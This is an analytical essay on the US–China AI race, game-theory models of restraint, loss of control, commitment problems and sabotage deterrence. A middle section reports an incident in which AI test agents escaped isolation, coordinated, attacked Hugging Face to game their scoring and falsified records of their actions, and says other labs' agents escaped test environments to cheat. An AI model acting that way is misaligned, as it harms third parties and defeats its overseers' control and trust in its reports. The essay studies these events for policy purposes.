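The payoffs in the trust dilemma are Katzke and Futerman's. The prisoner's dilemma here changes only the payoff for racing against a rival that holds back, from 2 to 12. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both sides race and get 1 each. In the trust dilemma, racing is better only if the rival also races.

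The dispute is largely about how much winning alone is worth. Katzke and Futerman think it is worth little because a winner has to get past three dangers. First, the rival may attack before the project is finished. A rival that can steal the technology has less reason to attack, but it also keeps pace. Second, the winner has to keep control of a system more powerful than any army. Third, the few people who run that system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

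A rough calculation shows that the type of game depends on the winner's chance of getting past each of these dangers. Suppose a clean victory is worth 12 and failure at any stage is worth nothing. If the chance is 55 percent each time, racing alone is worth about 2, and the game is a trust dilemma. If it is 95 percent, racing alone is worth 10.3, slightly more than joint restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes at about 94 percent, so someone who accepts these values and thinks the United States has even a one in ten chance of failing at each stage should conclude that it is in a trust dilemma.

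Restraint can be the better choice even if a side only partly trusts its rival. If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* exceeds one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that imperfect verification could be enough. But if winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would restrain itself. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but much harder to escape.

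In another example, a rational state chooses to race. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, with results it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore decides to build. An agreement would change that decision only if it lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

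A defender of racing first could reply that a lead in chips carries little of the danger in the trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing for superintelligence, and Anthropic's requests on chips and distillation fit that description better than a new Manhattan Project does. This reply is fair as long as the leader does not use its lead to build superintelligence first, but in most versions of race-then-restrain, the leader keeps building.

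The defender could also say that states care more about relative power than about safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this assumption and models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any state that slows down alone becomes less secure. This result follows immediately only because the measure of security leaves out disaster. The model therefore describes governments that ignore the danger. Governments may in fact behave this way, but the model gives no reason why they should.

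*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a stronger case because it includes the disaster and finds that players race however large it is. This can happen when a disaster would hurt a state equally whoever caused it. If the rival is going to build the system anyway, holding back gives up the prize without removing the danger. The argument depends on the rival going ahead regardless, which it would not do in a trust dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding accumulating shared risks to games between the two countries could create conditions for cooperation.

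The best objection may be that the two countries face different payoffs. Katzke and Futerman assume that both governments are rational and understand what superintelligence would mean. If China's government thinks AI is easy to control, its payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, even if the US government's are not. China then races regardless of what the United States does, and the best American response is to race too.

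### Does a lead make a joint pause easier?

Both tables above treat the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a gap between them. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Each state in the model either pauses or races. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of experts. In the harshest version, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and loss of control is worth −*C* to both states.

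The table applies the formulas in the paper's appendix to this version, with fairly little uncertainty about who would win. The leader in the right-hand column has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Equal rivals | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races |
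| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |

At a cost of 2, the lead rules out a joint pause. The leader is confident enough to pause, but the follower keeps racing because this is its only chance to win. The paused leader still wins 62 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 6 percent. That is lower than the 15 percent in a race between equals, but equals could have reached a joint pause, which carries no chance of disaster.

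When the cost is 5, the lead helps. The leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower, knowing this, prefers to pause too. Advocates of race-then-restrain expect something like this. But it works only if the follower is sufficiently afraid of losing control of AI, and a lead does not create that fear. In this model, convincing Beijing of the danger matters at least as much as keeping the lead.

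### Leaders that race and then pause

Some newer models let each side change its speed during the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can move at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, *g*, below that maximum. The danger begins when the best AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, and it may increase as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

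A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and fall at rate *β* with its rival's. If the risk from racing is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a slowdown can last, and racing regardless of the danger no longer makes sense. Between these two thresholds, the firms may either race or slow down together. With *g* = ½, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

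When the firms do slow down, the leader may race for a while and then pauses, much as race-then-restrain recommends. The follower keeps racing until it catches up, and from then on both advance only as fast as safety does. So the leader gives up its whole lead, and the restraint lasts because both firms want to avoid disaster, not because one of them is stronger. An American strategist who wants to slow down and stay ahead would not accept this outcome.

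If safety has fallen far enough behind, the leader in this model never stops to let it catch up, because it would lose more by waiting than it would gain. A country that races first and lets safety fall behind could therefore end up with no reason to pause. In the middle range of risk, the leader's choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, where the rival never slows down, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows to the speed of safety until the rival catches up and then races again, and 0.3448 if it races throughout, so it keeps racing.

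Information has almost the opposite effect here to the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. If firms can hide their internal models for a long time, a cheater can build a large lead before its rival responds, which makes it harder to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help rivals respond sooner, which supports the first of Amodei's steps toward pacing.

Openness is not always enough. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is very low, both race until disaster. When trust is intermediate, faster detection can make things worse for a while, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

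### What the models leave out

In both *Racing to the Precipice* and Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader starts out ahead, with no explanation of how it got there. Race-then-restrain requires a country to build a lead first, and how it does so matters, because chip controls may widen the lead but also increase the follower's enmity. Both models omit this effect, since enmity in them stays the same whatever the leader does.

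These models also leave out AI that speeds up its own development. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* the top speed never changes, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed* the chance of learning something new is the same in every period. With recursive self-improvement, a small lead could become very large within months, so a developer would lose more by pausing or falling behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) does model an AI takeoff, a period of very rapid progress. It separates the pressure to race into impatience, the harm that a disaster does to others, and competition with rivals. A secure lead could relieve only the pressure from competition, so even a firm with no close rival might move faster than is good for everyone else.

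Some of these papers discuss theft but leave it out of their equations. A theft could reduce the lead Δ to almost nothing after the leader had slowed down, and the leader would then have to choose its level of safety again from a much worse position.

In most of these models, a team can choose exactly how safe to be. Real developers do not know how much time alignment needs or whether their precautions work. A leader that believed it had reached *s* = 0.9 might be at 0.5.

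*Racing to the Precipice* also ends when the first AI succeeds, as does the model by Roussel and colleagues. In reality, the follower could build its own system a year later with fewer precautions, and a disaster caused by that system could still affect everyone.

The models of races between countries treat each country as a single player with fixed aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration faces an election every four years and may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run. The models also leave out the race among American companies.

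## Would the winner be able to control its AI, and willing to stop?

Winning the race helps a country only if it can control its AI. Its leaders must also be willing to slow down once ahead, which may be hard after years of hurrying. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues that control will probably fail first.

### Tegmark's argument

Tegmark's argument is about human-level general AI, which can do essentially every cognitive task at least as well as a person.

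1. Developers are closer to building such AI than to knowing how to control it.
2. A coalition that scales up quickly, as Amodei's entente would, will therefore probably build it before anyone can control it.
3. China will race too, and both sides will cut corners on safety.
4. Whoever finishes first will then have a system that it cannot control.
5. That system will take power from the winner as well as the loser, so no human wins.

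The argument depends only on whether the AI or the means of controlling it comes first, not on when. Tegmark's evidence in 2024 was that forecasts of human-level AI had shortened from decades to years, while alignment had proved harder than many researchers expected. AI companies also spent far less on alignment than on capabilities. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for control. Tegmark says any company that claims to have a plan but keeps it secret from competitors is lying, because a company that loses the race is much better off if the winner can control its AI.

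If he is right, race-then-restrain is circular, because the lead is meant to give the leader time to solve the control problem, but the leader has to control increasingly powerful systems while still building that lead. Tegmark points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with him that AI could take over, and "merely disagree in predicting that they will not lose control".

The objection is strongest against a lead that comes from scaling faster. A leader that gets ahead by slowing its rival, through export controls for example, doesn't use up its own time for safety work. But nearly every version of the plan combines scaling faster with slowing the rival.

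Tegmark's alternative is to build controllable AI tools and hold back human-level general AI. It relies on national safety standards, which he thinks each country would adopt out of self-interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. The standards would be numerical, like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Regulators expect an engine's chance of failing to be below 0.0001 percent per hour, and a reactor's chance of melting down to be below 0.0001 percent per year. For AI that might be uncontrollable, the standards would cover development as well as sale, and companies would have a strong financial reason to solve the control problem. Once both the United States and China had such rules, they could press other countries to adopt them.

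This approach doesn't require either country to trust the other at the start. But it does require each government to believe that it is itself in danger from uncontrolled AI, and regulators to tell a tool from something more dangerous. Tegmark defines a tool partly by whether people can control it, but they may not find out whether they can until they fail to. One reader of the essay objected that the way to win is "agreement", not refusing to play, and that treaty-making has gone badly for both nuclear weapons and the climate.

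### Could a careful leader keep control?

Amodei's main reply is that researchers can now study the problem properly, which they could not do in 2023. In September 2026, he called the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". On this view, Tegmark was right that control lagged behind capability in 2024, but wrong to expect that it always would.

Some of Tegmark's evidence was also weak. Another reader noted that several examples in a paper he cited on deceptive AI came from tests of what models could do, not what they tended to do. A model that can lie when a tester sets up the situation is less worrying than one that lies on its own initiative.

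Defenders can add that a leader doesn't have to release a dangerous model. With enough of a lead, it could study the model in the laboratory for months and fix it before releasing it to customers.

They can also argue that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it should be somebody careful. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the crude version of this argument, rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wants Anthropic to set an example that competitors feel pressure to follow. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also thinks well-made AI will be among the best defenses against badly made AI.

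The benefit of having a careful company in the lead depends on how hard AI is to control. If each extra precaution lowers the risk a little, the most careful company should lead. But if control requires a breakthrough that nobody has made, even the most careful company will lose control, perhaps a few months later than a reckless one would.

### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

The OpenAI incident that helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing is the best evidence so far on whether developers can control their models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It intended the AI agents in the test to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

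Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents were trying to cheat. Many had been given impossible tasks, and the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored. The break-in did not help them, since according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had misunderstood the scoring and most already had the answer they needed.

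The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. A few refused. One agent stopped when it noticed that the plan was unauthorized, then carried on after another agent told it to go. Training had apparently taught these models something about what they should not do, but not well enough to stop most of them from joining in when the task was difficult and many other agents were taking part.

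At least 20 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all of them small. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and showed no sign of trying to fool people. They also did not alter their written reasoning, which is largely why the investigators could determine what had happened. Developers can't count on having such evidence, because other research has found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its real goals, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out.

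OpenAI also missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the security team dealt with an outage the agents had caused, but its leaders did not grasp what the agents had been doing, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI's own alert came three days later.

Tegmark and Amodei can both find support in this incident. Amodei can point out that OpenAI already had good safeguards but had not applied them to the test. When OpenAI later gave the main model the instructions and software used in its customers' version of ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That makes the incident look like carelessness that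 a company with more time could correct.

But a hundredfold improvement may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If it had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and it took only one agent to set up the message board. OpenAI also already knew what to look for when it worked out which safeguards would have helped. A leader that is racing has to have the right safeguards in place for each new model before anything goes wrong.

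The incident weakens the argument that a leader can safely study a model before releasing it, because keeping a model in the laboratory protects outsiders only if the laboratory can contain it. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and it did so during a safety test.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents have also escaped from their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies. In August, Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than a month later, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it, and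 acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic. If even a company that prides itself on caution can be this unsure of its safeguards, governments should be wary of relying on a careful leader.

None of these failures was a permanent loss of control. OpenAI shut down the tests once it understood the problem, and the agents were trying to pass an exam, not to seize power. Still, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The fifth premise holds for today's models only in the limited sense that developers can regain control after losing it for days or weeks. It is much less likely to hold for the models a leader would build over another year or two of racing.

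*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes a November memo in which OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warn that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. More time for alignment would not remove that danger, so they want shared limits on how far AI is allowed to surpass people.

### Can a leading company stop?

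After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its work for two weeks. It stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It moved staff to security and alignment, and reported significant costs and delays to its research.

So a leading company can stop important work without a law, an agreement or a commanding lead over China. This counts against the claim that democracies have to win before they can be cautious. But the pause was short, covered only part of the company's work and followed a public embarrassment. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, speaks of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance, even while explaining the new precautions.

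Some of those precautions would cause little delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of whatever it covers. If it covered all of a laboratory's research, the laboratory could do about 83 percent as much with the same chips. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimates roughly imply, progress would be about 9 percent slower, a loss of about one month a year. Even the present lead of several months could absorb that. A problem that takes ten months to fix would require a much bigger lead and much more willpower.

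### "Afterwards" has no date

If Anthropic is right that the contest with China has no finish line, then a plan to race first and restrain AI afterwards has no set point at which the restraint would begin.

Anthropic describes four fronts in this contest: model capability, domestic adoption, global distribution, and political stability during the economic upheaval that AI causes. A country can be far ahead on one and behind on another. Advisers to an American president with an 18-month lead in models could still argue against slowing down because China was installing more robots or selling more AI to Africa.

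Even a leader that watched only models would have trouble knowing when it had won. Suppose the government decides it needs to be 12 months ahead before its companies slow down. If its estimate of the lead could be wrong by four months, it has to aim for 16. If it also wants to guard against a theft that would give a rival four months of progress, it has to aim for 20. Each margin is sensible, but together they postpone restraint by most of a year.

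A leader could plan to stop once its lead reaches a target, such as 12 months, or once a model shows signs of danger, such as concealing its actions. Advocates seldom separate having enough time to stop from needing to stop. The difficult case is a leader that has a dangerous model but is only six months ahead. Unless the plan covers this case in advance, the decision will fall to people under great pressure to continue.

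The closest thing to a finish line may be the runaway advantage that Amodei describes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a lead so large that nobody can catch up. To get that far, the leader would have to go through recursive self-improvement, the period when Aschenbrenner most wants a pause. A leader that slows down only once victory is certain will therefore have gone through the most dangerous period at full speed.

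Amodei's promise to stop if nobody can build AI safely has no clear trigger either. He doesn't say what evidence would convince him, so outsiders can't tell whether the condition has been met.

### Who wants to slow down?

Companies have strong financial reasons not to stop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and tells investors that its potential market is worth $30 trillion. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but says it comes second to commercial ambition, because Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Other companies disagree about whether to slow down. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Altman says that competitive pressure should never justify recklessness, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown.

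A company can also have a safety reason to stay ahead. Amodei admits that setting a good example works better from first place, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that thinks this way can always tell itself that if it slows down, it will lose the influence it needs to make AI safer. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei also concedes that setting a good example still works from second place, which makes this a weaker reason to lead than it first appears.

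In Washington, the desire to win is much stronger than the desire to stop. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and in September he said that AI needs no regulation. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) calls that position foolish. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks wants companies to slow down on their own if they are worried, and would rely on product liability instead of government approval.

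Sacks called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, while businesses that make small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that users can download and alter.

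Sacks is right about the fixed costs. Lawmakers could deal with much of the problem by applying the rules only above a certain size, although they would have to accept more risk from smaller models. Karpf is just as suspicious of Amodei's motives but draws the opposite conclusion. He wants tougher regulation that the industry doesn't design, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has suggested that the agency could enforce the rules much more aggressively. Both critics give reasons to care about who writes the rules, but neither shows that there should be no rules.

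Liability is useful but can't replace rules. Amodei wants both, and opposes any law that would shield a company from lawsuits merely because it complied with AI regulations. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will take more care, but it can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and after the worst disasters there might be nobody left to sue.

Defenders of the sixth premise assume that fear of China is what keeps governments from restraining AI. If so, a bigger lead should make restraint easier. But Sacks's objections here concern costs, small businesses and exaggerated fears, and a bigger lead wouldn't resolve any of them. It might even make them more persuasive, since officials who had just won by rejecting limits would see little reason to adopt any.

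### What if the winner abuses its power?

The plan requires the winner not only to stop dangerous research but also to restrain its use of the enormous power that a decisive lead would give it over everyone else. Amodei compares a conflict between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice.

He does not fully trust democracies with such power. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there might be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He also thinks existing law leaves gaps. It would probably be constitutional for the American government to record every conversation in public places, and it could use AI to work out most citizens' loyalties from the recordings.

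Amodei calls for new civil liberties laws and possibly a constitutional amendment. He also wants branches of government other than the executive to oversee the most dangerous tools. He counts AI companies among the threats because they have huge data centers and daily contact with millions of people, and he suggests they publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware in secret.

These are serious proposals, but a country could gain the lead before the safeguards are in place. If the United States secures a large lead by 2028, the officials who won it will soon hand it to a president whom voters have not yet chosen. Amodei himself writes that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding.

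The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* raises a more immediate worry, that a company trying to defend democracy against foreign autocrats could end up strengthening autocracy at home. Anthropic has a defense contract worth up to $200 million, and its models reach classified networks partly through the data company Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use to find migrants. The article doesn't show that those authorities use Anthropic's models, and it acknowledges that the arrangement doesn't clearly break Amodei's rules.

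Amodei would reply that an authoritarian winner would be worse. He compares AI-armed democracies to an immune system, which can turn on the body but is also essential to it. This is a good reason for democracies not to fall far behind, but a weaker reason for them to seek a decisive advantage, because the danger of abuse grows with the advantage.

Some measures that reduce the risk of losing control of AI also make a lead easier to abuse. If the US government gave most of the country's chips to one careful company, as happens in *AI 2027*, that company would have less competition and more time for alignment. But a few executives and officials would then control nearly all the country's most powerful AI.

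### What would make a promise to stop credible?

A promise to stop is credible if the people who made it can't easily take it back when stopping would hurt them. Companies can easily take back their published policies and the voluntary commitments that the leading ones signed at the White House in September 2026. According to VandeHei and Allen, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing.

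OpenAI has adopted one rule that would be a good model for a law. When its monitoring system issues the most severe kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The company set the threshold in advance, the threshold doesn't depend on China's progress, and the default is to pause. The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the rule and can change it.

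Lawmakers could apply the same principle to whole generations of models. A developer whose model reached a certain level of danger would have to stop training stronger ones until it had shown that its safeguards worked. Altman and Brockman propose something similar, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block both training and release. He also wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum standard, so that states can go further. Stricter state laws would help if a federal government set on winning chose not to use its powers. Thresholds in the law itself, which courts could enforce, would leave officials less discretion to let a dangerous model through.

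The thresholds need outside evaluators, because a model may behave differently when it works out how a test is scored. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to work out how a test was scored. Evaluators therefore have to see how a company trains its models and read the models' reasoning, as well as check test results.

Karpf doubts that evaluators will stay independent if companies let them in voluntarily. He points out that banks, which Amodei cites as a precedent, accept supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earned a fifth as much for similar work alongside the company's staff would probably soon apply for one of those jobs. If AI companies or their investors paid the evaluators equally well, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check. Karpf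 compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to act as a check on Enron.

The investigation at OpenAI shows both the value and the limits of voluntary access. METR took no payment from OpenAI, and its investigators published findings that embarrassed the company. But they had only six days at the company, looked mainly at one week of events and had to let OpenAI remove confidential information. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* suggested legally requiring companies to accept investigations of serious incidents, with access like that of the American agency that investigates plane crashes. Public funding and a ban on taking a job at a company soon after evaluating it would answer much of Karpf's objection.

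Karpf's charge that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is less convincing now than in September, because in November Amodei proposed binding legislation on all these points. Karpf could still object that the head of the leading company is proposing the rules, and the best answer would be for Congress to write stricter rules than Amodei asked for.

Even a good law would be hard to uphold if a developer with a six-month lead found a flaw that took ten months to repair. A firm threshold would require the developer to stop, and its Chinese rival would overtake it in the seventh month unless China stopped too. Congress would be tempted to add an exception for national security. But that exception would apply in the situation the law was written for, and every company in the race would ask for it.

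## Would a rival that is behind accept limits?

Suppose the United States gains a large lead, keeps control of its AI and decides to slow down. It would still need China to accept limits, or the danger would return when Chinese labs reached the same level. Advocates of racing first and restraining AI afterwards expect China to agree because it will be losing. But a losing country also has reason to obstruct the winner and distrust the winner's promises.

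### The case for bargaining from strength

A leader has more to offer or withhold than an equal does, such as chips, access to its best models and a share in new medicines. If the follower has no chance of winning, continuing to race brings it only expense and risk, so accepting even a modest offer leaves it better off.

A large lead also makes cheating less dangerous to the leader. If a Chinese lab were two years behind an American rival and secretly gained six months on it, the Chinese lab would still be 18 months behind. The same cheating would put it six months ahead if the two had started level. The United States could therefore accept looser inspections when it is far ahead, which Beijing would find easier to accept.

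Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, thinks pressure is already working. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he describes meeting Communist Party advisers, lab directors and security strategists in China around the time of the May 2026 summit. They all complained about specific American policies (export controls, limits on remote computing and blacklists of Chinese companies), then asked to talk about managing risk instead of competition. Beall wants a "competition floor", above which the United States would compete without restraint and tighten its export controls, and below which the two countries would coordinate on the weaponization of AI and on AI that escapes control. He says the first US-China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing because Washington had no leverage.

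That history is too simple. The Biden administration had already imposed export controls, and six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The complaints Beall heard show that the controls hurt, but not that China would limit its own AI to get them lifted.

*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade in China Focus, borrows three conditions for successful economic pressure from the political scientist William Norris. The target must need the trade more than the country applying the pressure does, it must have no good substitute, and the demand must be small enough for it to accept. American tariffs did not meet all three. China's share of direct US imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept rising as companies switched to suppliers in Vietnam,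 Mexico and Taiwan.

Advanced chips are harder for China to replace, because Huawei can make so few. It is less clear which side needs the other more, since China controls about 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earth minerals and has already restricted their export. How much China is asked to give up may matter most. Beijing could easily agree to test its models for help with biological weapons, but it is unlikely to accept permanent inferiority, however many chips it is offered.

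### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when a settlement could leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is gaining power can't credibly promise to honor today's bargain once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance.

If the American lead kept growing, China would become weaker relative to the United States. An example with invented numbers shows how a deal could then fail. Suppose the two countries will have 100 points of influence between them in a world with powerful AI, and each would lose 15 points in a confrontation. China could start one by sabotaging data centers, moving against Taiwan or cutting off rare earths. If it acts now, it expects to get 40 points, or 25 after its losses. The United States would get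 the other 60, or 45 after its losses.

Washington offers China 35 points if it stays calm, payable once the United States has won the race.

| Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontation now | 45 | 25 |
| China waits and Washington keeps its promise | 65 | 35 |
| China waits and Washington breaks its promise | 100 | 0 |

Both sides prefer a kept promise to a confrontation. But after an American victory, China would gain only 5 points from a confrontation and lose 15, so it would have to accept whatever Washington gave it, even nothing. Washington would then have no need to keep its promise. If Beijing foresees this, it acts now, and both sides end up worse off than if the promise had been kept.

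Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference would leave China dependent on American goodwill after an American victory. The entente Amodei proposed in 2024 has the same weakness. When Beall reminded one of his hosts that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis, the host replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Washington could avoid the problem by giving China at least 25 points now, in a form that it couldn't take back. China would then gain nothing by confronting the US. But the most valuable transfers, such as chips and technology, would also help China catch up.

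It could also stop the balance from shifting so far. If China could still expect 40 points in a later confrontation, it could safely wait, because Washington would have to keep offering it at least 25. This is awkward for race-then-restrain, because an American promise is more believable when the American lead is smaller.

Advocates can answer that a big enough lead would leave China with no useful way to act. If a confrontation did more than 40 points of harm to China, starting one would be worse for it than getting nothing. But China has nuclear weapons, skilled hackers, a large navy near Taiwan and control of important minerals. It would keep most of these for years after its labs fell behind, so the United States would probably face a long period in which China was losing but could still do great damage.

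If a deal let China catch up, Americans in turn would have to trust it to keep its word as an equal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as low.

Diplomats might try to make a deal hold with a commitment device, such as a large penalty for breaking it. Katzke and Futerman explain that a perfect device would make cooperation the best choice for a state even if its rival cheated. They doubt any realistic device could do this when a state thinks its survival is at stake, because no penalty would be large enough. They rely instead on both sides' fear of a race.

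### Could each side stop the other by sabotage?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a rival would do nothing while another state won. They describe a form of deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence. The rivals might begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its power supply or chips, and finally bomb its data centers. Since every state knows this, none has much to gain from making the bid.

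Hendrycks and his coauthors think roughly this situation already exists, because data centers are large, fragile and hard to hide. They want states to make it more stable by spelling out how they would escalate, building data centers away from cities and allowing some inspection.

If they are right, the United States may never get the decisive lead it hopes to negotiate from. But the threat of sabotage would also ease the commitment problem. If China could still wreck American data centers after falling behind, it would keep its 25 points, so Washington would have a reason to honor a deal. On this account, limits come from each side's ability to stop the other rather than from one side winning.

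The main difficulty is that a state would have to know its rival was close to superintelligence. Satellites can show how big a data center is but not what researchers have discovered inside it. OpenAI did not understand for weeks what its own agents were doing before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. During recursive self-improvement, it might have only months or weeks to notice a breakthrough, decide what it meant and act.

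Successful sabotage might also achieve little. A developer that loses a training run can start again from a saved copy, and a state that expects attacks can spread its work over many sites. Small acts of sabotage would look like ordinary technical failures, so they would be safe to carry out but useless as a warning.

Large attacks would send a clear warning but could start a war, since bombing an American data center would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. There is also no obvious threshold at which everyone would expect such an attack. Governments can recognize a nuclear test, but they might never agree on whether a model is a bid for domination or a better product. A nervous government might strike a harmless project because it feared it would soon be too late to act.

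Sabotage works best against a slow, visible project. It is least effective in the rapid final stage, when states would most want it to work, so both governments have a reason to prefer inspectors to sabotage.

### What China says it wants

Chinese officials have been fairly open about their conditions. Around the beginning of September 2026, China Central Television published a post that many observers took as a signal before the next round of talks. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) analyzes the post, in which the broadcaster wanted the two countries to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition" and Washington to prove that any rules would bind American companies as much as Chinese ones. It named Anthropic and called for outside audits of how American companies identify threats. It was open to joint testing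 and possibly regulation if the capabilities in question could cause serious harm.

The Center for American Progress thinks the demand for equal rules has mostly been met. American officials had restricted the release of several American models while leaving Chinese open-weight models alone, state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. That judgment is a little generous, because the federal government keeps its rules for frontier models secret, so Beijing can't check them.

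When Xi opened the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, he said that AI must always remain under human control. Most coverage focused on his support for openness, which usually means open-weight models. That openness conflicts with control because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

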